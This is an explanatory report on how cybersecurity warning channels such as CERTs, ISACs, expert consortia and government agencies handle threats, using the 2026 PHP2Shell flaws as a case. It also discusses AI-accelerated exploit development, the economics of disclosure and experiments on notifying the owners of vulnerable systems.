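# Expert Warning Channels and AI Capability Jumps: The Record of Industry Briefings, ISACs, CERT Advisories and Government Alerts

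## What a warning channel is and who runs one

A warning channel consists of the people, rules and tools that carry news of a threat from those who detect it to those who can act on it. Computer security has had formal channels since 1988. They include emergency response teams, information centers shared by companies in one industry, groups of experts who assemble to deal with a particular threat, and government agencies. For most of their history, these bodies have dealt with software flaws, each of which had a name and eventually a fix. By 2026 they were also passing on warnings about what AI models can do, including an April briefing on AI hacking. It is not at all clear that channels built to handle software flaws suit that purpose.

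An ordinary software flaw shows how a warning channel works. The programming language PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose server language is known, according to survey figures cited in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). In October 2026 its developers repaired two related flaws that researchers had nicknamed PHP2Shell. In one, if a visitor's request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as sound. On a common type of server, with default settings, a stranger without a password could use that error to run commands on the machine. The method for doing so is called an exploit, and the repair is called a patch. The patch came out on 21 October as four new versions of PHP, one for each line that the project still supports. This account comes from *Today's PHP Security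 Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers.

An advisory is the notice that tells owners about all this. One of the earliest, CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), went out on the evening of 20 October, before the patch. CERT-EU, the response team for the European Union's institutions, listed the two flaws by their public catalog numbers, gave their severity as 9.2 out of 10, and announced the hour the patch would be released. It advised organizations to find their PHP systems, prepare to patch at once, and consider taking offline any they could not patch.

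### Six links

Protecting a system through a warning takes six steps. Someone detects the threat, someone verifies that it is real, and someone who knows about it decides to tell others. The warning then reaches the people exposed, who understand what it means for their own systems and act on it. If any step fails, those systems remain as vulnerable as if nobody had noticed the threat.

PHP's trouble began early in the chain. In 2024 a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory error while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. The security team had a theory of how an attacker might exploit the error but no concrete method. Every fix they drafted would have broken existing software or created a new weakness, and the team worked by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay, which left users unprotected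 for about two years after those first signs, "a structural failure".

The chain restarted on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif supplied proof, a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day. Checking such reports is slow. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom must read each report and try to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help the team sort reports, but AI-assisted research is also why so many more arrive.

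Delivery was easy in this case because the story was news all over the world, but it is normally hard. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviewed 15 large warning operations and found that email remains the established way to reach thousands of system owners, although many messages never arrive and many contact details are wrong.

In the PHP case, operators had more trouble understanding the warning than receiving it. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that they spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package, and how to tell that it had been installed. Some companies and governments that did understand took hundreds of websites offline, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Others had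 no patch to install because they ran versions that the project no longer supports. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. Not all of those addresses were open to attack, but the security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. A month later the warning had to go out again, when PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

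### The four kinds of body

The oldest kind is the computer emergency response team, or CERT. On 2 November 1988, somebody released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected to the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Two people involved in the response, Scherlis and Squires, wrote to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to recommend a team on duty around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA set one up at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organization could keep experts on every kind of computer, so the new team would rely mainly on a network of technical experts, site managers, officials, companies and investigators.

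CERTs still work in roughly this way. A CERT takes in reports, finds the right people at the company responsible, helps them settle a publication date, and publishes. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that CERT/CC, as the Carnegie Mellon team is now known, posts Vulnerability Notes on its website, usually at the same time as the software maker or the person who reported the flaw publishes. Governments pay for most national teams, and many companies run private ones for their own products and networks. Each team is responsible for directly helping a defined group (in 1988, research users of the internet), but anyone can read its public advisories. CERTs generally cannot compel anyone to act, so if a software maker doesn't respond, a CERT can keep writing to it or publish without its cooperation.

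Information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, began with a presidential directive. In May 1998 President Clinton signed the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), on protecting banking, energy, water and similar systems from attack. He instructed officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of those systems to create such a center, and let the owners design it. He wanted it to resemble the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, in having technical expertise, good statistics, and no regulatory or police role. In January 2001 nineteen technology companies formed the fourth such center, according to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001).

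When a member reports an intrusion, the center's analysts normally remove details that would identify the victim and send the rest to other members and, where useful, to the government. Members commonly pay dues and are the main audience, so a firm that has not joined may hear nothing. Joining and reporting are voluntary, and the center cannot order a member to fix anything. Clinton's advisers evidently expected reluctance, since the directive also commissioned studies of companies' legal liability for what they share and of how secrecy rules hamper useful sharing.

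An expert consortium has no routine work and forms when specialists from several organizations come together because something has happened or may soon happen. Their employers usually lend them at their own expense. The group that handled PHP2Shell consisted of the Foundation's developers, Calif, OpenAI, the security firm Wiz, and the distributors who package PHP for their own customers. Governments sometimes convene such groups before an emergency. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gathered about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and abroad for two rehearsals of an invented emergency, then used what it learned to write a playbook for voluntarily reporting incidents and flaws in AI systems. A consortium can warn anyone its members can reach, which may be a great many people, but it has only its reputation to persuade them to act.

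Of the bodies that run warning channels, only government agencies have some power to give orders, and they use it narrowly. Clinton's directive also turned an FBI office into a national warning center, which could alert the ISACs and the owners of critical systems directly. Outside extreme emergencies, its staff had to consult the White House's coordinator before publicly warning of imminent attacks by foreign powers or international terrorists, and the intelligence agencies before passing on anything those agencies had supplied. Both rules guarded against careless alarms but slowed the decision to warn. Taxpayers fund such agencies, whose alerts are mostly public and mainly advice. In *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, for example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was "encouraging" organizations to prepare for immediate updating. CISA can give orders, but only to federal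 civilian agencies, which must meet the repair deadlines in its KEV list, a catalog of flaws already under attack.

### Who learns first

A warning about a flaw also informs attackers, and the main defense against that is the order in which people are told. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines coordinated disclosure as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while a repair is under way. The finder tells the software maker privately, and a coordinator such as a CERT may help if there are many makers or if they disagree. All of them agree to keep silent until a set date, which is called an embargo, and then publish the flaw and patch together. The owners of affected systems must then install the patch. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos distinguish this from notification, which comes later, when somebody scans the internet for machines that still have a publicly known flaw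 and writes to their owners. Notification can involve thousands of strangers, compared with perhaps a handful of software makers in disclosure.

Embargoes leak, and CERT/CC warns that the risk grows with the number of parties and the length of the embargo. The PHP embargo held for ten weeks. On 20 October the catalog numbers appeared online, in a forum post with some wrong details. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. The PHP team brought the release forward a day, to 21 October. Hours before that release, the distributor Chainguard shipped the patch to its own customers, which also gave attackers a copy to study while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not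 hold up and that the decision would have been wrong even if they had.

That dispute bears on time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack. InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the release. On that evidence the interval was negative. But attempts can fail. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) notes that the security firm Huntress had seen no attacks among its partners' customers by 10 a.m. Eastern time on 21 October. Successful attacks were not reported as confirmed until 27 October, in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026), which also described growing scrutiny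 of a security profession whose earlier warnings had been slow to come true. The time to exploit for this flaw was therefore negative if one counts attempts, and most of a week if one counts successes. Lorenc was probably right that somebody was trying. CERT/CC does treat evidence of attacks as a strong reason to publish sooner, but to everybody, whereas Chainguard's early patch went to its own customers.

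When information should be shared only within limits, response teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender attaches to a message. FIRST (2022), the international association of such teams, maintains the standard. RED restricts a message to the individuals who receive it. AMBER lets them share it inside their organization and with clients who need it, and AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing with a wider community of peers but not public posting, and CLEAR sets no limit on sharing. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) describes the looser labels to American officials in much the same terms. The labels have no legal force. Millar, in *On Nov. 1, CISA Upgrades to Traffic Light Protocol 2.0*, counts this as a strength, because a label that rests on trust works across borders and between organizations of every type. But the labels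 can also keep a warning from people who could act on it. A hospital that receives an AMBER+STRICT warning about its booking system, for example, may not forward it to the contractor who runs the system.

### Flaw warnings and capability warnings

Everything so far concerns flaw warnings, which name one weakness and usually come with a fix. Wiz's researchers drew a different lesson from the same episode. In remarks that Alspach quotes, they wrote that the faulty code had been in PHP for more than a decade, but that it had become easier to turn it into a working attack. They said one researcher using frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, did in a week what would once have taken an expert team months.

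If Wiz is right, an organization that installs patches once a month has become much easier to attack without changing anything it does. Its schedule was tolerable when attackers needed months to build an exploit. A capability jump is a gain in what AI models can do that is larger or earlier than defenders had planned for. Because the definition depends on defenders' plans, the same new model can be a jump for a water company but not for a bank that had planned for it.

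A capability warning tells people that someone, or some AI model, can now do something harmful, without naming a weakness or a fix. The line between this and an ordinary advisory is not perfectly sharp. When CERT-EU issued its advisory on 20 October, it had no technical details and no patch to offer, but it gave the product, the catalog numbers and the hour at which a fix would arrive, which was enough for an administrator to plan the next day's work. Suppose the same team had written in July that AI models could now find and exploit old memory errors in widely used software. That would have been true, and arguably more important, but the administrator would have had no version number to look up and no way to tell when the job was finished.

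Verifying a software flaw means reproducing it on a test server, but verifying an AI capability requires access to the model, which its developer may not have released. A capability warning also has no obvious list of recipients, because nearly everyone who runs software is exposed. CERT/CC cautions that announcing a problem without a specific course of action can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists, and a capability may never have a single remedy. A good capability warning can still recommend general measures, such as patching faster or taking old systems off the internet. But most defenders had heard that advice many times before any AI model could write an exploit, and an internet scan can't show how many followed it because of the warning.

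## What theory says a warning is worth

Some of the organizations that act after a warning would have acted without it, so counting everyone who acted overstates what the warning did. Suppose that N organizations are exposed to a threat and a warning reaches a share r of them. Of those it reaches, a share a1 act in time, and a share a0 would have acted in time anyway. The number of organizations that the warning protects is then

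N × r × (a1 − a0)

If a warning reaches 6,000 of 10,000 exposed organizations (a reach of 0.6) and 30% of those act in time (a1 = 0.30), 1,800 act. But 10% of the 6,000, or 600, would have acted in time without the warning (a0 = 0.10), so the warning protects 1,200 more organizations. If the 4,000 it missed also act at the 10% rate, 7,800 organizations are still exposed when the attack comes.

The share a0 has to describe the organizations that the warning reached, which are probably better than average at patching, because people who read security advisories tend to install patches. If a quarter of these organizations would have acted anyway, the same warning protects 300 organizations, not 1,200, but the number of patched systems counted afterwards would be the same. Researchers therefore run experiments that notify some owners and not others. The formula also leaves out attackers, who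 may strike sooner because of a public warning, leaving less time to act. If a1 falls below a0 as a result, the number protected is negative.

### Lead time

Whether owners act in time depends on how much time they have. Suppose that they fix half of the remaining systems every h days, so that half are safe after h days and three quarters after twice as long. By day T they have fixed a share of

1 − 2^(−T/h)

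If h is 30 days, owners have fixed about 21% of systems when the attack comes ten days after the warning, and about 2% when it comes one day after.

The share of systems protected here depends only on the ratio of T to h. If attackers become ten times faster and lead time falls from ten days to one, owners have to halve the number of exposed systems every three days instead of every thirty to protect the same 21%.

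| Lead time | Half fixed every 30 days | Half fixed every 10 days | Half fixed every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 10 days | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| 30 days | 50% | 88% | over 99% |

On this view, a warning helps by shortening h. If organizations fix half of their exposed systems every 60 days without the warning, and those that read it fix half every 20 days, then after ten days a0 is about 0.11 and a1 is about 0.29, close to the figures in the first example. With the same reach as in that example, the warning protects about 1,100 organizations. If the attack comes after one day, it protects about 135, even though its readers still fix systems three times as fast.

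The smooth curve is wrong in several places. Owners need time to find their systems and test a patch, so many fix nothing in the first days, while those with automatic updates may finish within hours. The one-day figure could therefore be too high or too low. An organization that patches monthly fixes all its systems on one day. If those days are spread evenly across the month, a third of such organizations are safe after ten days, compared with 21% on the curve. The curve also climbs towards 100%, but real repairs may stop well short of that. If half of the systems never get a patch, as Cisco Talos estimated for PHP, every percentage in the table halves.

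The curve also assumes that everyone is attacked on day T, but attackers work through their targets over time. Suppose that every g days they hit half of the systems they have not yet tried. Owners then fix a share g/(g + h) of systems before an attacker reaches them. With h at 30 days, that share is 25% when g is ten days and about 3% when g is one. To protect the same share, defenders must still speed up by the same factor as attackers.

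### Acting on an uncertain warning

Most warnings are uncertain, and acting on them costs money. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if the harm occurs and the organization has not acted, and p the probability of the harm. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, and acting costs C, so an organization should act when p is greater than C/L. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), every firm aims to minimize its expected loss from a breach plus its spending on security, and this rule follows from that goal.

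A warning might put the chance of attack this week at 2% for any organization with a certain kind of server. A bank that could take its server offline for $200,000 to avoid a $50 million breach should act on any probability above 0.4%, so it should act on this warning. A clinic that would have to cancel $20,000 worth of appointments to avoid a $200,000 loss should act only on a probability above 10%, so it should carry on working.

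On the same figures, the bank can be right to act on every warning even if about 249 in 250 come to nothing, and the clinic can be right even if nine in ten do. If a channel's warnings come true one time in fifty, the bank should therefore act on them and the clinic should not. If the channel labels them all "critical", the clinic will learn to ignore it, and will probably also ignore the rare warning that is 30% likely to come true. If the channel published its estimate of p, both could decide for themselves. False alarms are also hard to count, because when owners act and no harm follows, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked.

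The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a quarter, because the clinic's contractor needs two weeks to make the change, the clinic's threshold rises from 10% to 40%. The rule also assumes that an organization cares only about averages. A clinic that would close after losing $200,000 should act at probabilities well below 10%. L includes only what the organization itself would lose, so the clinic's calculation leaves out the harm to patients whose records leak. The rule is therefore a better guide to what an organization will do than to what the public would want.

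Capability warnings change both sides of the comparison. A general measure such as patching weekly instead of monthly would stop many different attacks, so p should be the chance that at least one of them occurs, which may be quite high even if each is unlikely. But the cost of weekly patching recurs every week, whereas the cost of an emergency shutdown is temporary.

### Why organizations keep quiet

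Warnings also depend on someone being willing to share what they know. Gordon and colleagues modeled two firms, each of which would lose a fixed sum if breached, whatever happened to the other. When one firm shares, some of what it learned from its own security spending also protects the other, at no direct cost to the firm that shares.

In the simplest version, a partner's information replaces a firm's own spending dollar for dollar. If two identical firms would each spend $90,000 alone, and each must share half of what it learns, then by the paper's formula each spends $60,000 and receives the equivalent of $30,000 from the other. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less. In the general version, security can rise or fall. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending enough to raise its chance of a breach from 0.185% to 0.194%.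 The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk.

All this assumes that somebody can make the firms share. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose, they conclude that neither will share anything. If firm A shares more, firm B can spend less, and then B has less knowledge to pass back, so A ends up worse off for having shared. The same is true for B. Strictly, the model rules out only mutual sharing, because a firm whose partner shares nothing neither gains nor loses by sharing. In practice, even a small cost, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, would probably be enough to stop that firm from sharing.

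The argument depends on shared information substituting for spending. That is reasonable for a shared solution, which saves the recipient work, but not for many warnings. A hospital that learns that criminals are attacking its brand of firewall has more reason to spend money on the firewall that day. Gordon and colleagues accept in a footnote that spending would rise in such a case, but call the case unrealistic. If it does occur, the incentive reverses, because B responds to A's warning by spending more and then has more to share, so A gains from having spoken. The free-riding model therefore explains why firms keep their methods to themselves better than it explains why they would keep quiet about an attack in progress.

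Firms have other reasons to keep quiet about an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists legal risk under privacy and antitrust law, the risk that the information will help competitors, and the fear that sales or the stock price will fall. Gordon and colleagues leave out most of these to show that sharing can fail even without them. Their evidence was thin. In a 2002 survey they cite, about 48% of respondents told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% told an ISAC. Free riding would explain those figures, but so would embarrassment, or that ISACs were only a few years old and many respondents may not have belonged to one.

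Gordon and colleagues also sketch a remedy. The center would charge each member for the losses the others suffered and pay it a fixed subsidy, so that each firm would bear the cost of withholding information. The center would need to verify each firm's losses and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. No center is likely to have that information, and a firm that hides its breaches would hide its losses too.

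### When rivals gain from sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, concluded that close competitors are more likely than other firms to help each other. In their model, two firms that sell similar products decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing is risky because news of a firm's breaches may leak and drive away its customers. The paper gives an example from January 2003, when the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT/CC, saying that CERT/CC had passed its reports of flaws to third parties.

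In the model, firms benefit from sharing because customers trust a firm more when they know it works with its rival on security. When one firm shares, its rival's product becomes easier to sell, so the rival raises its price, which allows the first firm to raise its own. Firms with nearly identical products share the most because they have the most to gain from avoiding a price war. Larger firms also share more, because they earn the higher price on more sales.

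The result depends on customers rewarding cooperation, and Gal-Or and Ghose say that if sharing puts customers off, neither firm will share anything. Some of the technology companies that formed an ISAC in 2001 sold security products to large corporations, which might well notice and care. Bank depositors have probably never heard of their bank's ISAC, and a water company usually has no rival. The model assumes that the cost of leaks overtakes the benefit before firms share everything, so its prediction that they will share some information but not all of it is more an assumption than a finding. Some security costs, such as an outside contractor's fees, grow with sales. If shared information lowers those costs for a rival, the rival is more likely to cut prices, so firms have less reason to share.

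Even when rivals share, they share less than would be best for them and their customers combined. An ISAC that coordinated its members' decisions would do better, although Gal-Or and Ghose caution that members might use it to fix prices, which would leave customers worse off.

### Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers

A software vendor pays the full cost of producing a patch, but its customers bear much of the loss if the patch is late. The threat of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the length of the embargo before publication as a tool for reducing the total harm to society. In earlier work the three had concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best. The deadline should be short enough to push the vendor and long enough that users are not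 exposed without a patch. The right length depends on how much faster vendors work under pressure and how much faster attackers work once they know of the flaw, and Arora and colleagues tried to measure both.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which may mean that its contacts and analysis have some value of their own.

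These figures are less secure than they look, because finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, independently reanalyses the data, which cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those reported privately. The post suggests that people report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those soonest. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that patches took about 35% longer under private disclosure. But that conclusion seems to rest on a misreading of the model. The model estimates the chance of a patch appearing on any given day, and the average effect of private disclosure on that chance is positive, which ordinarily means a faster patch, although the effect is negative for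 flaws of average severity in 2003. The model also fits poorly, as the post acknowledges. The reanalysis therefore does not confirm the 29-day figure and may count against it.

Publishing a working attack goes further than describing a flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. The study found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the fix as more urgent. Because the study covered only exploited flaws, it left out cases in which publication led to a fix and no attack followed.

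The second measurement concerns attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, start from the premise that building an attack has a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only if enough systems are still vulnerable. Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it but also lets users take precautions. A patch protects the users who install it but also shows attackers what was wrong, which lowers the cost of building an attack. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

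To find out, they recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They searched this traffic for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws and found them on 44. Compared with flaws that stayed secret, publishing a flaw without a patch raised attacks by 0.74 a day on each decoy, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.33. Patching a flaw that was already public lowered attacks by 0.48 a day, with a standard error of 0.24. Patching a secret flaw raised them by 0.25 a day, which could easily be chance. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when there was a patch and 40 days after when there was none, which suggests attackers were learning from the patches.

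The direction of the publishing effect is fairly believable, but its size is not. A regression that compares each flaw with itself puts the effect at only 0.11 attacks a day, and it shows more attacks after a patch, whereas the simpler comparison showed fewer. Another of the paper's models predicts about 35 attacks a day on a flaw a year after publication, but the honeypots recorded fewer than one a day on average on published flaws. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organization.

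A rough calculation shows how much the size of the increase in attacks matters. Suppose that a vendor patches t days after publication, or t + 29 days after a private report, and that a flaw draws s attacks a day while secret and u once public. Publishing leads to fewer attacks before the patch only if t is less than 29 × s / (u − s). Secret flaws drew 0.55 attacks a day on the honeypots. For publishing to reduce the total, the vendor must patch within about 145 days if publishing adds 0.11 attacks a day, or within about 22 days if it adds 0.74. The calculation combines two different sets of flaws, counts attacks rather than damage, and assumes the 29-day figure is right, so neither deadline deserves much confidence.

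Attackers find some flaws themselves, so keeping a flaw secret can leave users exposed, a risk the honeypots were poorly placed to detect. Dumitraș, a computer security researcher, and colleagues used data from 11 million computers to time 18 attacks on flaws that were not yet public. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of eight months, and these are minimums, since the first recorded use may not have been the first. The study covered only flaws that attackers did find, so it doesn't show how often they find one. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models software makers, users and a hacker, and finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If AI models are making that search much easier, as the PHP episode suggests, keeping a flaw secret protects people less than it used to.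 Publishing still may not always be better, since AI may also make it easier to turn a published flaw into an attack.

It also matters who holds the information in the meantime. Kannan and Telang compared a CERT, which takes reports passively and serves everyone, with a business that trades in information about flaws. They found that an unregulated business almost always does worse for society than a CERT because it has an incentive to leak what it knows, presumably because attacks on outsiders make its service more valuable. The outcome improves if the business does not leak, but even then it does better than a CERT only under certain conditions. Chainguard's early release of the PHP patch to its own customers was a much milder case, since it can be explained without supposing that Chainguard wanted outsiders to come to harm.

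## Experiments that notified some owners and not others

Many owners fix a flaw without being warned. To measure what a warning adds, researchers pick a control group of owners at random, tell them nothing, and count how many fix the flaw anyway.

Several teams have run such experiments since 2014. They scan the internet for machines with a particular flaw, look up an address for whoever runs each one, write to a random selection of the addresses, and keep scanning for several weeks. They generally count everyone they wrote to, including people who never saw the message. The difference between the groups is therefore reach multiplied by the change in behavior among those reached, or r × (a1 − a0) in the previous section.

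Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include its secret keys. OpenSSL's developers released a fix on 7 April 2014, amid worldwide publicity. Seventeen days later, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues still counted 588,686 vulnerable machines, as they reported in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. They excluded embedded devices, many of which nobody could patch at the time, and the machines of two large organizations that did not manage them directly. That left about 150,000 machines and some 4,600 email addresses that network operators had listed for abuse reports. The researchers emailed a random half of these addresses on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Each email listed the operator's vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide.

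After one day, 20.6% of the operators who had received the email had begun patching, compared with 10.8% of those still waiting for it. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The paper reports this as a 47% relative increase. In absolute terms the gap is 12.7 percentage points, or about one additional operator who began patching for every eight the researchers emailed.

The experiment counted an operator as having begun repairs once it had fixed a single machine, and the average operator had more than 30. It is therefore a much better measure of how many operators reacted than of how many machines became safe. Because the control half got its own email after nine days, both halves ended up at about 57%. The emails clearly brought repairs forward, but the experiment can't show whether they raised the final total.

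All 17 operators who answered a survey had known about Heartbleed and acted on it before the email came. Most often, they said they had machines that were still vulnerable because they did not control them directly or because their own scans had missed them. If those 17 were typical, the useful part of the email was the list of vulnerable machines.

### Writing to owners or going through a CERT

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared writing to each operator of a vulnerable machine with handing the whole list to a CERT. The study covered about 310,000 machines with three kinds of problem. Some were industrial control systems, which run things like factory equipment, and anyone on the internet could reach them. Others had firewalls that kept strangers out over IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, but let them in over IPv6, the newer one. The rest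 were amplifiers, servers that attackers can trick into flooding a victim with traffic.

The researchers divided the operators' abuse addresses at random. They emailed some directly, sent other cases to the CERT of the country concerned, and asked US-CERT, the American government's team, to pass others to its foreign counterparts. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019), a dissertation that includes the experiment, reports that two days after a detailed direct email, 9.8% of operators with the firewall problem had fixed at least one machine, compared with 3.1% when the case went to a national CERT and 1.4% when it went through US-CERT. For industrial systems the figures were 6.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%. After two weeks, operators who got the detailed email had fixed the firewall problem at 2.4 times the control rate and the industrial one at three times.

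The US-CERT group did no better than operators who received no notice. Li suspects that the agency never passed the list on, and one national CERT that should have received part of it said it had received nothing. National CERTs' responses varied widely, and some appear to have ignored the reports.

Even the best treatment led at most 18% of operators to fix anything. From the fifth day, notified operators with the firewall problem fixed machines no faster than the control group, and a second round of messages had no further effect. No message had a measurable effect on amplifiers, probably because their operators had already heard several such appeals and still let attackers use their machines.

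The firewall result is weaker than the industrial systems result because it had no true control group. A paper on the firewall problem was about to appear, and the researchers thought it wrong to leave anyone uninformed, so they used the repair rate of the preceding 25 days as the comparison. In all three cases, a machine that had gone offline or changed its address could look repaired, although that would have inflated the control figures too.

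When an operator has customers, a warning can go to them instead. *Make notifications great again* (Cetin, Ganán and colleagues, 2017) studied nameservers, the machines that translate website names into numerical addresses. A bad setting on some of them let outsiders alter the records. The researchers wrote either to the companies running the nameservers or to the customers whose domain names were at risk, on the theory that a worried customer would press the company to act. Writing to the company directly worked slightly better. Some recipients also got a link to a website that demonstrated the flaw on their own system, but few used it, and they did no better than those who got an ordinary message.

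Owners whom the researchers reached were more likely to fix the problem than those in the control groups, but working addresses were so hard to find that the owners reached may well have been more diligent than the rest. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos put the highest repair rate in that experiment at about 20%.

A later campaign against the same bad setting went entirely through CERTs. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes six months of discussions with them, after which 54% of the nameservers and 98% of the vulnerable domains were safe. Those totals include any repairs that would have happened anyway, so they are not directly comparable with Li's results. The approach was also very different, since Li's experiment sent US-CERT a single email asking it to forward a list. That experiment probably shows that an unsolicited request to a CERT is a poor way to reach owners, but it is much weaker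 evidence of what a CERT can do when it works actively on the problem.

### Most reports go unopened

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, ran an experiment in early 2016 on 44,790 websites. Of these, 43,865 used the publishing software WordPress and had flaws for which a patch already existed. The other 925 were among the 10,000 most popular sites and had flaws, found by the researchers, that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had told the owners.

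The researchers randomly divided the sites into five equal groups. They contacted four of the groups, each through a different channel: standard addresses such as info@ followed by the site's name, the site's registered owner, the hosting company, or CERTs and other coordinators. The fifth group was the control. Each message linked to a technical report, and the researchers sent two reminders.

Recipients opened 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8%. About 40% of the opened reports led to a repair. A month after the first message, 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable.

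| Type of flaw | Control group fixed | Notified groups fixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress, patch available | 23.3% | 25.8% | 2.5 points |
| Flaws unknown to the owner | 2.2% | 12.6% | 10.4 points |

The WordPress messages look twice as successful as the others if the control group is ignored, but only about a quarter as successful when it is taken into account. Owners often upgrade WordPress without being warned, and 1,134 of the 8,773 control sites moved to a safe version during the experiment. No update existed for the unknown flaws, so almost nobody fixed them by accident. Luck slightly improved the result in the second row, because nine of the 93 repaired sites shared a faulty script from an outside supplier. A single repair fixed all nine on the same day, and none of them happened to be in the control group.

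Most of the loss occurred before owners could decide whether to act. On the two direct channels, the researchers could confirm delivery for only 1,150 of 17,916 sites. Every message bounced for 5,232 sites, and for more than half of the total the researchers could not tell whether any message had arrived. Hosting companies were easier to reach but no more useful. The five largest were responsible for 2,082 of the sites and opened none of the reports.

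Coordinators did better, and their group had the highest repair rate for unknown flaws, at 16.8%. Much of this result came from Ops-T, a closed community of security professionals who vet one another, which accounted for 36 of the 70 reports opened in that group. Eighteen of the 20 national CERTs responded, but ten of those opened no reports, and Stock and colleagues think they probably forwarded nothing. Germany's CERT was more willing than most to forward the messages, and it had dealt with the German researchers before. The results from Ops-T and Germany's CERT suggest that an intermediary works when it already trusts the sender, although the experiment did not assign trust at random.

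### Why people read a warning and do nothing

Two years later Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, looked into the losses. They studied more than 24,000 websites that either ran a version of WordPress with known flaws or had left a folder open to the public that contained the site's source code and sometimes its passwords. They called the open folder the Git problem, after the software that creates it. Six groups got differently designed emails, and a control group got none.

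After six weeks, owners had fixed about 24% of the notified Git sites and 13% of the control sites. For WordPress the figures were 16.5% and 14.2%, and only one of the six designs did better than the control group by more than chance would explain. WordPress had been able to update itself since 2013, so the sites still vulnerable were probably ones nobody maintained.

One version of the email included an image that loaded from the researchers' server when someone opened the email. Of the 1,548 owners of Git sites who were sent this version, at least 490 opened it. Of those, 129 also opened the report, and 96 of the 129 fixed the problem. Spam filters explain some of the unopened emails. Recipients with Google addresses opened about 10% of the emails, compared with 37% at providers other than Google and Microsoft.

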